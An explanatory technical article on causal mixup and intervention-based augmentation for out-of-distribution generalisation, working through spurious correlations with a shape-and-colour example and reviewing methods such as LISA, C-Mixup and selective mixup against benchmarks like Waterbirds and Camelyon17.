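# Causal mixup and intervention-based augmentation for out-of-distribution generalisation

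## Why predictors fail when the data change, and what an intervention would do

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is a model's ability to predict well on data that differ from its training data. Such a difference, called a distribution shift, can come from a new hospital, a new camera or a later year. The standard training method, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), offers little protection against these shifts. It picks, from all the rules a model can represent, the one with the lowest average error on the training examples. This criterion does not distinguish features that will keep their relation to the label from those that merely happened to correlate with it in the training data. Causal mixup and intervention-based augmentation are attempts to fix this by changing the training examples.

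Animal photographs are a standard example. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, gave a commercial image-labelling service pictures of cows. It returned "cow" with 99% confidence when the setting was an alpine pasture, but on a beach it returned labels such as "water" and "seashore", and at best "mammal". They then measured the problem with camera traps, fixed cameras that fire when they detect heat or motion, at 20 sites in the American Southwest. A network trained on ten of the sites misclassified 19.06% of animal images from those same sites and 41.04% from nine new ones, although the region was the same and the overall mix of species was similar. Training already included random crops, flips and colour distortion, so routine augmentation had not closed the gap. Cropping each image to the animal cut the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%, so the surroundings mattered,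 but the error still more than doubled at new sites. Lighting and camera type still affect the cropped images and may account for some of that increase. The error rates come from a 2018 network and are out of date, but the images are still used. *WildIng* (2026) pairs them with photographs from the Serengeti to test recognition under geographical shift.

### Shape and colour

A simple example shows why this happens. Each image contains one figure with a shape and a colour, and has a label of 0 or 1. The two labels are equally common. Shape matches the label in 75% of the training images, and colour matches it in 90%. Among images with the same label, shape and colour vary independently. After deployment, colour matches the label in only 10% of images, while shape still matches it in 75%.

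Shape is then a stable feature because its relation to the label persists under the shift. Colour is a nuisance feature, which can change while the label stays the same. Its link with the label is a spurious correlation, which holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere.

| Which features agree with the label | Share of images in training | Share of images in use |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 67.5% | 7.5% |
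| Colour only | 22.5% | 2.5% |
| Shape only | 7.5% | 67.5% |
| Neither | 2.5% | 22.5% |

ERM learns to predict from colour alone. Shape and colour point to different labels in 30% of the training images, and colour is right in three quarters of those, so the most accurate rule on the training data always follows colour. Adding shape to that rule would change none of its predictions. The rule is 90% accurate in training but only 10% accurate in use, far worse than chance. A rule based on shape alone would be 75% accurate in both, but ERM rejects it because its training accuracy is lower. More training data from the same source would not help, because it would only make the 90% estimate more precise. In *Causal Machine Learning*, a survey of the field, Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) call this reliance on predictive features "a feature, not a bug", since ignoring such a feature would be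 wasteful unless there were some reason to ignore it.

The numbers are slightly simplified from Colored MNIST, a test based on handwritten digits that was introduced in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). The label records whether the digit is below 5, with a random 25% of labels flipped. Colour agrees with the label for 80% of the images in one training set, 90% in another and 10% in the test set. A rule that used only colour would score 85% on the pooled training images and 10% on the test images. A network trained by ERM scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% on the test. It can only have gained the extra 2.4 points in training by fitting accidents of those particular images, because the flipped labels leave no other pattern that would raise the score. The same kind of network, given greyscale images, scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% on the test, close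 to the 75% that is the best possible without colour.

Keeping the two training sets separate matters because colour looks like an excellent predictor within each, and only the difference between 80% and 90% suggests that it is unreliable. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the habit of pooling and shuffling data removes this clue. Their method leaves the images unchanged and penalises a model when the best classifier on top of its internal features differs between the sets. It scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test. Many of the augmentation methods also require the domain of each example, meaning the source or condition of collection, such as a hospital, a year or an image style.

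Sheth, Moraffah and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Generalization*, repeat an existing distinction between two kinds of shift. In correlation shift, the link between label and domain changes. In diversity shift, the new data have a different style altogether, as when a model trained on photographs of horses is tested on sketches and cartoons of them. The running colour example is purely correlation shift, but real data often mix the two.

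### What an intervention changes

How can a landscape predict an animal that it did not cause? A structural causal model (SCM) gives a precise answer. It is a set of equations, one per variable, each giving that variable as a function of its direct causes and some random noise. Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2021), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, use such a model for photographs of cows and camels. The country where somebody took the photograph, *c*, influences both the landscape, *d*, and the animal, *y*. In Switzerland a cow on a green pasture is a likelier sight than a camel or a desert. The landscape gives the picture its background colours and textures, *h_d*. The animal gives it a body shape, *h_y*. The image, *x*, combines them:

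- *c* → *d* → *h_d* → *x*
- *c* → *y* → *h_y* → *x*

There is no arrow between the landscape *d* and the animal *y*, but the country *c* causes both. This makes the country a confounder, and a hidden one when the data set does not record it. The path *d* ← *c* → *y* is called a backdoor path because it begins with an arrow into *d*. It creates an association between *d* and *y* even though *d* has no causal influence on *y*. The background features *h_d* descend from *d*, so they also predict the animal.

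In an invented example, half the photographs come from a country where 90% of the animals are cows and 90% of the landscapes are pastures, and half come from a country where both figures are 10%. Within each country, animal and landscape are independent. In the pooled photographs, 82% of the animals on pastures are cows, compared with 50% of all animals.

Now compare finding a landscape with setting one. The do-operator, written do(·), marks the difference. Kaddour and colleagues illustrate it with the pressure gauge on an espresso machine: a reading of zero is informative about the boiler, but if somebody breaks the gauge and forces the needle to zero, the pressure stays where it was. In the model of the photographs, an intervention do(*d*) deletes the equation that made the landscape depend on the country and puts a value from outside in its place. The arrow *c* → *d* disappears, and the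 backdoor path with it. What remains is

p(*y* | do(*d*)) = p(*y*).

With the invented numbers, assigning landscapes at random lowers the share of cows among the animals on pastures from 82% to 50%. Each country's cows and camels then appear on pastures in the same proportions as in the country as a whole, so knowing the landscape doesn't help predict the animal.

If the photographers had recorded the country, statistics alone would have been enough. Backdoor adjustment takes the share of cows on pastures within each country (90% and 10%) and averages the shares, weighted by how common each country is, which again gives 50%. This adjustment isn't possible when the confounder is hidden, and a real intervention would require moving a cow into a desert. Ilse and colleagues propose simulating the intervention by editing the finished picture. Randomly perturbing the image's colours stands in for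 a noise intervention, which sets the background features to random values. The simulation is faithful only if the edit gives the same picture that changing the landscape before the shot would have given.

In the shape and colour example, the intervention repaints every training image red or green with equal probability, leaving its shape and label unchanged. Colour then agrees with the label half the time. Shape is right and colour wrong in 37.5% of the training images, and the reverse is true in 12.5%, so ERM, itself unchanged, now predicts from shape. Its accuracy is 75% both in training and in use.

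Not every image has to be repainted in this example. If a random fraction *r* of the images gets a new colour, colour agrees with the label in 90% − 40% × *r* of them. Shape becomes the better guide when this falls below 75%, which happens once *r* exceeds 37.5%. A rough intervention can therefore change which label the model picks, even though the remaining correlation still affects its confidence. If the shift never happens and colour still agrees with the label 90% of the time, the model trained on repainted images is 15 points less accurate than one trained on the originals.

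### Predicting a cause from its effects

In the cow-and-camel model, the arrows run from the animal to the image, but the classifier predicts the animal from the image. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues call this anticausal prediction in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012). Their example is handwritten digit recognition, where a person's intention to write a 7 guides the hand that produces the image, so the label causes the pixels. Predicting how a cell splices a stretch of genetic code, by contrast, runs from cause to effect.

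The causal direction between input and label determines what stays fixed when the data change. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that a mechanism, the distribution of an effect given its cause, does not depend on how common each cause is. If the inputs cause the label, then a change in the inputs gives no reason to expect their relation to the label to change. If the label causes the inputs, the distribution of inputs given the label stays fixed, but the classifier needs the distribution of labels given the input, which changes with the frequency of the labels.

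How well shape predicts the label after the data change depends on which one causes the other. Balanced training data in which the two match 75% of the time are identical in both cases. If the label causes the shape, and label 1 rises from half of the cases to 90%, each label still produces its matching shape 75% of the time. But a shape that points to label 1 is now right 96% of the time (0.675 out of 0.70), and a shape that points to label 0 is wrong 75% of the time, so the most accurate rule is to always answer 1. If the shape causes the label, as in Colored MNIST, where the label is a noisy function of the digit, shape is right 75% of the time however common each shape becomes.

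Researchers disagree about whether ordinary image classification is causal or anticausal. Ilse and colleagues hold that most domain-generalisation problems are anticausal, and *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) recalls the similar observation that classifiers "more often seemed to solve anticausal problems". In the dialogue that ends Arjovsky and colleagues' paper, one student argues that the label in a photograph collection is a human annotator's response to the pixels, so the pixels cause the label. Another replies that a tumour biopsy is not a response to the patient's X-ray. Both students seem to be right about their own data sets, so it would be a mistake to give one answer for all images.

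The features worth keeping are therefore better called "stable" than "causal". Under the definitions of Arjovsky and colleagues, a predictor that stays invariant under every valid intervention uses only the direct causes of the label. In the cow-and-camel model, no such cause is visible in the image, so that predictor could only make a constant guess. Body shape is an effect of the animal, but it is still a good feature to rely on. Other effects are unreliable. In a small numerical model from the same paper, the target Y is a cause X₁ plus noise, and X₂ is Y plus a smaller amount of noise. With a noise variance of 10 in X₁ and in Y, least squares puts a weight of 10/11 on the effect X₂ and 1/11 on the cause. If an intervention then sets X₂ to a million, the prediction rises with it, although Y has not changed.

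*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) describes variants of Colored MNIST in which colour predicts the label because the label influences the colour, because a confounder affects both, or because a selection rule keeps some combinations of colour and digit more often than others. Recolouring each image by coin toss breaks the link in all of these variants. However, someone must already know that colour is the nuisance, since nobody can learn this from the training data alone.

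### Two remedies and a loose name

One way to put this into practice is mixup, which Ilse and colleagues describe as making new training examples by interpolating linearly between two existing ones. With a weight λ between 0 and 1, the new input is λ*x*ᵢ + (1 − λ)*x*ⱼ and the new label is λ*y*ᵢ + (1 − λ)*y*ⱼ. Blending a red and a green image that share a label preserves the label while partly cancelling the colours. Randomly drawn pairs would not do this reliably, because the average colour would still track the average label, so the choice of pairs matters a great deal. *C-Mixup* (2022) gives an example from regression, where the task is to predict an object's pose. The training objects are red or blue and the test objects are green, and mixing examples with close pose labels averages out the colour.

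The alternative is to change the nuisance feature directly, as an intervention would, by repainting the figure, replacing the background, or generating new data from a causal model with one equation changed. Practitioners in medical imaging and robotics were already augmenting their data by rules of thumb when Ilse and colleagues offered a causal explanation of why this worked. The approaches overlap, since pasting a cow from one photograph onto the desert in another both recombines examples and imitates an intervention.

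"Causal mixup" is a loose label for several methods, not the name of one established algorithm, so a result for one method is not evidence for the others. *C-Mixup* selects pairs by label. *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup* (2023) examines mixup restricted to pairs that meet a rule, such as same label and different domain. *Mixstyle-Entropy* (2024) uses "causal intervention" in its subtitle. Decoupled-Mixup, as *Decompose and Compose* (2024) describes it, separates the informative parts of images from the noise-prone parts and mixes each kind separately. The broader term "causal data augmentation" is also loose. Sheth and colleagues apply it to a method that generates counterfactual features for estimating human poses, another that passes images through small random networks to change their appearance while keeping shapes intact, and a third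 that shifts a model's internal context features along a gradient.

*CausalMix* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a name similar to causal mixup, but it is a method for choosing the proportions of coding, mathematics, safety and other data used to fine-tune a language model. It does not blend examples or edit features. It treats the proportions as a treatment, in the sense used in medical statistics, and estimates their effect on later performance from 512 training runs of a small model.

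## Mixing pairs of examples chosen by label and domain

Mixup dates from 2018 and is usually used to reduce overfitting. It trains the model on blends of two examples and their labels, with weights λ and 1 − λ. In classification, the label is a list of numbers with a 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, so a blend of 70% cat and 30% dog has the label 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. The weight λ is drawn from a Beta distribution, which is defined on the interval from 0 to 1 and is symmetric about one half when its two parameters are equal. The worked numbers below use Beta(2, 2), which peaks at one half.

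### Random pairs and chosen pairs

In the running example, let label, shape and colour each be +1 or −1. Colour agrees with the label in 90% of the training images, so the mean of their product is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Colour and label each have mean 0 and variance 1, so 0.8 is also their correlation. Shape agrees with the label in 75% of the images, which gives a correlation of 0.5.

Suppose that mixup picks both images at random. The blended colour is *c*′ = λ*c*₁ + (1 − λ)*c*₂, and the blended label *y*′ has the same form. The two images are independent, so products such as *c*₁*y*₂ average to zero, leaving

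Cov(*c*′, *y*′) = E[λ² + (1 − λ)²] × Cov(*c*, *y*)

Var(*c*′) = E[λ² + (1 − λ)²] × Var(*c*)

The variance of the label shrinks by the same factor, which is 0.6 for Beta(2, 2). The covariance falls from 0.8 to 0.48 and both variances fall from 1 to 0.6, so the correlation is still 0.48 / 0.6 = 0.8. The correlations between all other pairs of variables are also unchanged. A least-squares model trained on the blended images therefore gets the same weights as one trained on the originals, 0.71 for colour and 0.21 for shape, and its predictions always follow colour.

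When each image is paired with one that has the same label but the other colour, *c*₂ = −*c*₁, so the blended colour is (2λ − 1)*c*₁. If λ is symmetric about one half, 2λ − 1 is symmetric about zero, so the blended colour has the same distribution for both labels and does not help predict the label. Shape predicts the label better than before, because both shapes usually match the shared label and averaging them removes some of the noise.

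Pairing images that have the same colour but different labels also removes the correlation between colour and label. Blending leaves the colour unchanged, but the label becomes (2λ − 1)*y*₁, which is equally likely to be positive or negative whatever the colour is. Shape still correlates with the label, but more weakly, because most of the blended labels are close to zero.

| How the two images relate | Correlation of colour with label | Correlation of shape with label |
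|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Random pair | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Same label, any colour | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Same label, different colour | 0 | 0.60 |
| Different label, same colour | 0 | 0.32 |

The third row matters for some of the methods below. If two images are chosen because they share a label, without regard to colour, both usually have the common colour for that label. Blending them removes noise from colour as well as from shape, so a linear model relies on colour exactly as strongly as before.

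The symmetry of λ also matters. If λ averaged two thirds and the larger weight went to an image drawn at random from the training data, colour would keep a third of its original covariance with the label even in same-label, different-colour pairs, because that image would usually have the common colour for its label.

Either way of choosing pairs also raises the share of images whose colour is rare for their label from 10% to 50%. *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup* attributes much of the benefit to this resampling.

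### LISA

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, turned the two pairing rules into a training algorithm called LISA. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of examples and a weight λ, which comes from Beta(2, 2) in their experiments.
2. With probability *p*, pair every example in the batch with a random one that has the same label and a different domain. Otherwise, pair every example with one that has a different label and the same domain.
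3. Blend the inputs and labels of each pair and update the model on the results.

Yao and colleagues choose *p* by cross-validation. They expect same-domain pairs to help most when domain and label are strongly correlated, and same-label pairs to help most when there are many domains. They used *p* = 0.5 on three datasets with two domains each and *p* = 1, meaning same-label pairs only, on the other six. Some image experiments average pixels, and others use CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another. For text, they average a language model's internal representations, because averaging words makes no sense.

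They also prove that LISA has a lower worst-group error than ERM or random mixup under certain conditions. A group is a combination of label and domain, and worst-group error is the highest error on any group. The proof assumes two equally common labels and two equally common domains, with each of the two rare groups making up less than a quarter of the data. It also assumes that inputs within each group are normally distributed, with the same spread in every group, and that the classifier is linear and fitted by least squares.

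The most important assumption is that the difference between the average inputs of the two classes, Δ, is the same in every domain. Pooling the domains adds the effect of the domain to this difference, which gives a different vector, Δ̃. The theorem applies when Δ̃ points in a sufficiently different direction from Δ, as it does when the spurious correlation is strong. LISA's worst-group error is then lower for any *p*, up to a term that vanishes once the sample is large relative to the number of features and the rare groups are not too small. With unlimited data, random mixup has exactly the same error as ERM, for the reason given above. A companion theorem extends the ordering to an unseen domain, under further conditions on where that domain lies.

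The theorem illustrates the mechanism but guarantees little about the benchmarks on which Yao and colleagues tested it, because real data may not meet its conditions. A constant Δ means that the domain shifts every input by the same amount, whatever its label. This could describe a hospital whose scanner darkens every image, but not one whose patients have a different form of the disease. Another condition ties λ to the distance between the classes. For Beta(2, 2), the pooled class averages can be little more than one standard deviation apart, so the classes must overlap heavily, whereas photographs of birds are much easier to tell apart.

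### Results under known spurious correlations

Waterbirds, a very common benchmark in work on spurious correlations, consists of bird photographs pasted onto landscapes. The task is to distinguish waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. Of the 4,795 training images, 3,498 show landbirds on land, 1,057 show waterbirds on water, 184 show landbirds on water and 56 show waterbirds on land. A model can therefore classify 95% of the training images correctly using only the background.

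CivilComments contains about 450,000 comments on online articles, and a model has to classify each comment as toxic or not. The domains are eight demographic identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religion, Black and White. A model may learn to mistake the mention of an identity for a sign of toxicity.

Yao and colleagues also used Colored MNIST and CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which hair colour and gender are correlated. They compared LISA with, among others, upweighting, which gives rare groups more weight in training, and GroupDRO, which concentrates training on the group with the highest current loss. Worst-group accuracies, in percent, were:

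| Method | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.0 | 63.7 | 47.8 | 56.0 |
| Random mixup | 3.1 | 56.2 | 46.4 | 67.2 |
| Upweighting | 66.0 | 88.0 | 83.3 | 69.2 |
| Random mixup with upweighting | 71.8 | 85.6 | 88.0 | 66.1 |
| GroupDRO | 68.6 | 90.6 | 87.2 | 70.0 |
| LISA | 73.3 | 89.2 | 89.3 | 72.6 |

As the calculation predicts, random mixup did little or nothing for the worst group on three of the four datasets. The calculation doesn't explain the exception, CivilComments. LISA scored highest on every dataset except Waterbirds, where GroupDRO beat it. But upweighting, which doesn't mix examples, accounts for 24.3 of LISA's 25.5-point gain over ERM on Waterbirds and 13.2 of its 16.6-point gain on CivilComments. LISA also reduced average accuracy from 97.0% to 91.8% on Waterbirds and from 92.2% to 89.2% on CivilComments. These results are averages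 of three runs with ResNet-50 and DistilBERT, which were common choices in 2022 but are small by current standards.

Yao and colleagues found some direct evidence that LISA suppresses the nuisance feature. They trained a simple classifier to guess the colour of a Colored MNIST image from the model's raw outputs. The classifier was right 82.9% of the time when the model was trained with ERM, 92.3% with random mixup and 58.4% with LISA.

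They also equalised the group sizes, which left no spurious correlation to cancel. Random mixup then did slightly better than LISA, by 88.2% to 87.1% on Waterbirds and by 88.9% to 87.2% on CelebA. According to *C-Mixup*, the original mixup experiments had already shown that blending only within a label works less well than blending at random in ordinary classification. Restricting the pairs therefore slightly reduces performance when the restriction isn't needed.

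### Results in new domains

The other datasets test a model in domains that were absent from training. Four of them come from WILDS, a benchmark collection of shifts that occur in practice. Camelyon17 consists of small images of lymph-node tissue, some of which contain tumours. The training images come from three hospitals and the test images from another. ERM reached 70.3% accuracy and LISA 77.1%, averaged over ten runs, although the standard deviation between runs was more than 6 points for both methods. The other gains were smaller:

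- On satellite images taken after the training period (FMoW), accuracy in the worst region rose from 32.3% to 35.5%.
- On microscope images of cells from new experimental batches (RxRx1), accuracy rose from 29.9% to 31.9%.
- On Amazon reviews by new reviewers, accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile rose from 53.8% to 54.7%.

Cancelling a spurious correlation cannot be the main explanation for the result on Camelyon17, because there was almost no correlation to cancel. Yao and colleagues measured the association between label and domain with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). It was 0.87 on Waterbirds and 0.0004 on Camelyon17. On Camelyon17, FMoW and RxRx1, they ignored the domains and paired any two examples with the same label, since this worked best. Blending only images that shared both a label and a hospital scored 75.5% on Camelyon17,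 so most of the improvement there did not require blending images from different hospitals. On RxRx1, however, the same restriction lowered accuracy to 24.4%, below ERM.

The last dataset, MetaShift, allows some control over the size of the shift. The task is to distinguish cats from dogs in photographs taken on shelves. The training cats are on sofas and beds, while the setting of the training dogs is varied to resemble the test set less and less. In the nearest setting, LISA's worst-group accuracy was 81.3%, against 80.1% for ERM. In the furthest, where the dogs were on beaches or with surfboards, it was 37.5% against 33.2%. LISA's advantage grew with the shift, but in the furthest setting both methods did worse than random guessing on the worst group.

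### Pairing without domain labels

LISA's pairing rules need a recorded domain for every example and discrete labels that either match or differ. *C-Mixup* needs neither. It is designed for regression, where labels are continuous quantities such as angles and random blending can produce examples with badly wrong labels. For instance, blending a front view of an object with a rear view produces a double exposure, but mixup gives it the angle of a side view. On a dataset of aerofoil noise measurements with no distribution shift, the typical error was 2.90 without mixup, 3.73 with random mixup and 2.72 with C-Mixup.

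The method draws the partner *j* for example *i* with a probability proportional to

exp(−(*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ)² / 2σ²)

so examples with close labels are the likeliest partners. A very small σ makes the method behave like ERM, and a very large one turns it back into random mixup. In the illustration with red and blue objects, which come from a dataset called ShapeNet1D, partners with similar poses can be of either colour. Choosing partners by the similarity of their pixels would tend to match red with red and blue with blue. *C-Mixup* reports no scores for this coloured version.

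The illustration works because colour is unrelated to pose. If colour were correlated with the label, examples with close labels would also have similar colours, as in the "same label, any colour" row of the table above, and blending them would leave the correlation largely intact. The method's theorem on distribution shift has the same limitation. It assumes that the nuisance features are independent of the label, and that every training example has a near-twin in another domain with the same stable features and the opposite nuisance features. Blending the twins then cancels the nuisance features, but because these are independent of the label, the theorem does not cover spurious correlations.

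One experiment did contain a spurious correlation. The task was to predict how far an item of clothing had been rotated in an image. In the training images, the colour changed from blue to red as the angle increased, and in the test images this relation was reversed. C-Mixup had an error of 0.146, about a tenth lower than ERM's 0.162. The error was 0.153 for invariant risk minimisation and 0.176 for random mixup.

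The gains under natural shifts varied. For predictions of video-game players' reaction times, the error in the worst league fell from 10.18 to 7.36, although the best competing method reached 7.44. For violent crime rates in American states absent from training, the error in the worst domain fell from 0.173 to 0.146. For wealth in unseen countries, estimated from satellite images, the correlation between predicted and actual values in the worst domain rose only from 0.50 to 0.53. These results, like LISA's, are from 2022.

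*SelecMix*, also from 2022, mixes the same two kinds of pairs as LISA but infers the nuisance feature instead of reading it from a domain label. These "contradicting pairs" either share a label but differ in the nuisance feature, or share the nuisance feature but differ in label. SelecMix trains an auxiliary model that exaggerates whatever is easiest to learn, on the assumption that networks learn spurious features first. Two examples are treated as sharing the nuisance feature if this model represents them similarly. If the stable feature were the easiest to learn, the method would cancel that feature instead. The assumption holds in the running example because colour is the stronger predictor in training.

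### Blends that land in the wrong class

Blending can do harm when the midpoint between two inputs already has a meaning, which the muddy colour between red and green did not. Suppose a classifier grades tissue stains as light, medium or dark. A blend of a light and a dark stain looks medium, but its label is half light and half dark. *For Better or For Worse?* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2024) cites earlier theoretical work in which blends that coincide with real training points prevent a model from fitting the original data. Blending only within a label reduces this risk but does not remove it. If the class "abnormal" contained both very light and very dark stains, blending two abnormal samples could give a normal-looking one.

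Lu, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue in *FIXED* that having several domains makes such collisions more likely. In one of their toy examples, a blend of a class A member from the first domain and a class B member from the second lands among the class B members of the first domain, but half of its label is A. The change of domain moved the blend in a direction that the label does not reflect.

Lu and colleagues blend the network's internal features after removing information about the domain. To remove it, they train a second network to identify the domain from these features, while the main network learns features that make this difficult. Another term in the loss pushes the classes apart, so that fewer blends fall into the wrong class. They report 6.5% higher accuracy than the best competing method at recognising human activities from sensor data.

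FIXED chooses its pairs at random, so it relies on the domain-removal step to deal with spurious correlations. But when domain and label are correlated, removing information about the domain also removes information about the label. In the running example, shape and colour agree in 70% of the training images because both tend to follow the label, so features with no information about colour would also have to lose information about shape. The method seems better suited to data in which every domain has roughly the same mix of labels.

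### Soft labels and low-variance features

Blending can also turn the hard labels 0 and 1 into a "soft" label such as 0.7. Chidambaram and Ge found that soft labels can themselves push a model towards spurious features. They studied both mixup and label smoothing, which leaves the inputs unchanged and replaces a label of 1 with, for instance, 0.95.

With hard labels, the loss keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in the right answer. A feature that separates the classes by a wide margin is therefore useful even if its exact value varies from image to image. With a label of 0.95, the loss is lowest when the model's output is 0.95, and greater confidence increases the loss. A feature with the same value in every image of a class lets the model hit this target every time. Adding a variable feature moves the output away from the target, even when that feature indicates the right class.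 Mixup has a similar effect, except that the target depends on λ.

The low-variance feature can easily be the spurious one, because a real object varies in pose, size and lighting, while a spurious marker such as a fixed background or a hospital's stamp can be almost identical in every image.

Chidambaram and Ge prove a version of this for linear models with two classes. They divide the features into a low-variance set and a high-variance set, and assume that the low-variance set has some average relation to the label. Under random mixup or label smoothing, the weight on the high-variance features shrinks to zero as the within-class variance of the low-variance features goes to zero. Under ordinary training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the high-variance features receive at least half of the total squared weight if they separate the classes better. For neural networks, they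 prove only that the mixup and label-smoothing losses penalise variation in the model's outputs within a class, which does not determine which features the model uses.

They tested the prediction on photographs of aeroplanes and cars. In every training image, they set the red value of the top-left pixel to a small number whose sign indicated the class, and they left the test images unmodified. They then trained linear classifiers with 20 strengths each of mixup, label smoothing and weight decay. The models trained with mixup or label smoothing had a high test error at every strength and relied almost entirely on the altered pixel. Every non-zero amount of weight decay gave a much lower error. A small neural network trained on handwritten digits showed the same pattern. In that experiment, each digit had its own very dark background colour, and the colours were swapped between digits in the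 test set.

The comparison favours weight decay by design. The altered pixel had a small value, so a model needed a large weight to use it, and weight decay penalises large weights. Chidambaram and Ge acknowledge that weight decay needed dark backgrounds to succeed, while mixup would have failed with brighter colours too. They also describe their experiments as small-scale. Earlier theoretical work had found that mixup helps networks learn several features when ordinary training learns only some. Chidambaram and Ge see no contradiction, because the useful features in one of those analyses were constant within each class, so there was no low-variance shortcut to learn instead.

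LISA's results with random mixup only partly fit this account. Compared with ERM, random mixup lowered worst-group accuracy by 7.5 points on Waterbirds, as expected if it strengthened the reliance on backgrounds, but raised it by 11.2 points on CivilComments.

Choosing the pairs by domain removes the problem for the recorded nuisance feature, because that feature then has no average relation to the label, as the proof requires. It does not protect against an unrecorded nuisance feature. Suppose the hospital is recorded, but a mark that one type of scanner leaves on every positive image is not. Blending a positive and a negative image from the same hospital then produces a half-strength mark and a half-positive label. The mark still predicts the label perfectly, and training on the soft labels further favours a model that uses it.

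## How much of the gain comes from resampling

A pairing rule such as LISA's determines which examples are blended together, and it also changes how often each group appears in training. Ordinary resampling can produce the second effect without any blending, by drawing some examples more often than others. Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad try to separate the two effects in *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup* (first version 2023, final version ICML 2024).

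### How a pairing rule changes the training data

To form a pair, selective mixup takes the first example at random from the training data and the second from the examples that satisfy the rule. Suppose there are two labels, a share *p* of the examples has label 1, and the rule asks for a different label. The first example then has label 1 with probability *p*. The second has label 1 whenever the first has label 0, which happens with probability 1 − *p*. The share of label 1 among all the examples in the pairs is therefore

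½*p* + ½(1 − *p*) = ½

However unbalanced the original data, the model sees the two labels equally often.

For any number of labels, Teney and colleagues prove the weaker result that the different-label rule never lowers the entropy of the label distribution. Entropy, −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the share of label *i*, is highest when all labels are equally common. In the proof, label *i* makes up (1 − *p*ᵢ)/(*C* − 1) of the second examples, where *C* is the number of labels. If three labels have shares of 80%, 10% and 10%, their shares become 10%, 45% and 45% among the second examples, and 45%, 27.5% and 27.5% overall.

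The formula assumes that the second example is equally likely to have any of the other labels. If it is instead drawn at random from all eligible examples, the most common label ends up at 49% rather than 45%. The entropy still cannot fall, but it hardly rises when there are many labels and none is dominant.

A rule that only requires the two examples to have the same label does no resampling, because the second examples have the same distribution as the first. Any gain from that rule must come from the blending.

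Rules that combine label and domain change the balance of groups as well. These are the shares of each group that Teney and colleagues measured on Waterbirds, where the domain is the background:

| How training draws the images | Landbird on land | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73% | 1% | 4% | 22% |
| Pairs with different labels | 48% | 3% | 3% | 46% |
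| Pairs with the same label, different backgrounds | 39% | 12% | 37% | 12% |
| Pairs with the same background, different labels | 36% | 38% | 13% | 13% |
| Resampling to equal groups | 24% | 24% | 26% | 26% |

Requiring only different labels balances the labels but leaves 94% of the birds on their usual background. Both combined rules break the link between bird and background, but each leaves an imbalance. The same-label rule leaves three landbirds for every waterbird. The same-background rule balances the labels on each background but leaves land backgrounds in about three quarters of the images. Only direct resampling brings each of the four groups close to a quarter of the images.

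### The same pairs without the blending

To measure the effect of these changes alone, Teney and colleagues introduced a control called selective sampling. It chooses pairs by the same rule as selective mixup but adds both examples to the training batch without blending them, then randomly drops half the batch to keep its size the same. Any difference from ERM must therefore come from resampling. They say that no earlier study of selective mixup had included this control.

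They tested it on five datasets, with nine random seeds per method. They chose datasets on which selective mixup had already shown improvements, so the results don't measure how often it helps in general.

On Waterbirds, the best rule was to pair images with the same background and different labels, but it performed only about as well as resampling to equal groups. The rules ranked in a similar order with and without blending, and random mixup was worse than ERM. Teney and colleagues conclude that the success of selective mixup on this dataset is entirely due to resampling. In the main experiment, they trained only a linear classifier on the outputs of a fixed, pre-trained network, so blending could not change the features. But they found similar results for a smaller set of methods when they trained the whole network.

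Three of the other datasets come from *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of gradual change over time. They trained models on data from earlier years and tested them on later years, scoring both the average and the worst test period. Performance was 20% lower on average on the later years. Several families of methods, including the one they placed LISA in, did not substantially improve on ERM.

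The Yearbook dataset contains 33,431 portraits from American high schools, taken between 1930 and 2013. Models are trained on the portraits from before 1970 to predict the student's gender. One gender is slightly more common in the training data. Resampling to equal labels clearly improved accuracy in the worst test period, and unblended pairs helped only when their labels had to differ, as the derivation above would suggest. But blending pairs with the same label, which involves no resampling, also did significantly better than ERM. This is the study's clearest evidence that mixing itself can help. Equal-label resampling combined with same-label mixing beat every other method on the dataset.

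In the arXiv dataset, a model assigns preprints to one of 172 subject categories from their titles alone. The vocabulary of the fields changes over time. Yao, Choi and colleagues give the example of "neural network attack", a phrase that began in computer security and later became more common in machine learning. Every selective-mixup rule did well, and each also beat ERM when used without blending. Random mixup improved on ERM too, so Teney and colleagues attribute the results to both resampling and blending. Resampling to equalise the labels was very harmful because the test categories were far from equally common, so it overcorrected the imbalance.

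Accuracy on this dataset closely followed the distance between the training and test label distributions. As a check, Teney and colleagues resampled the training data to match the test set's label distribution, which nobody could do in practice. The resulting accuracy was close to what the trend across the other sampling rules predicted.

MIMIC-Readmission contains hospital records as diagnosis and treatment codes. The task is to predict whether a patient will return within 15 days. Models are trained on records from 2008 to 2013 and tested on later ones. The network used in earlier work was less accurate than always predicting the more common label, so Teney and colleagues switched to a simpler model and to AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

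Random mixup and equal-label resampling each improved on ERM. Drawing pairs with different labels did as well as equal-label resampling, as expected, since the two are equivalent here. Blending those pairs added a little more. But when Teney and colleagues combined equal-label resampling with random partners, blending the pairs made almost no difference.

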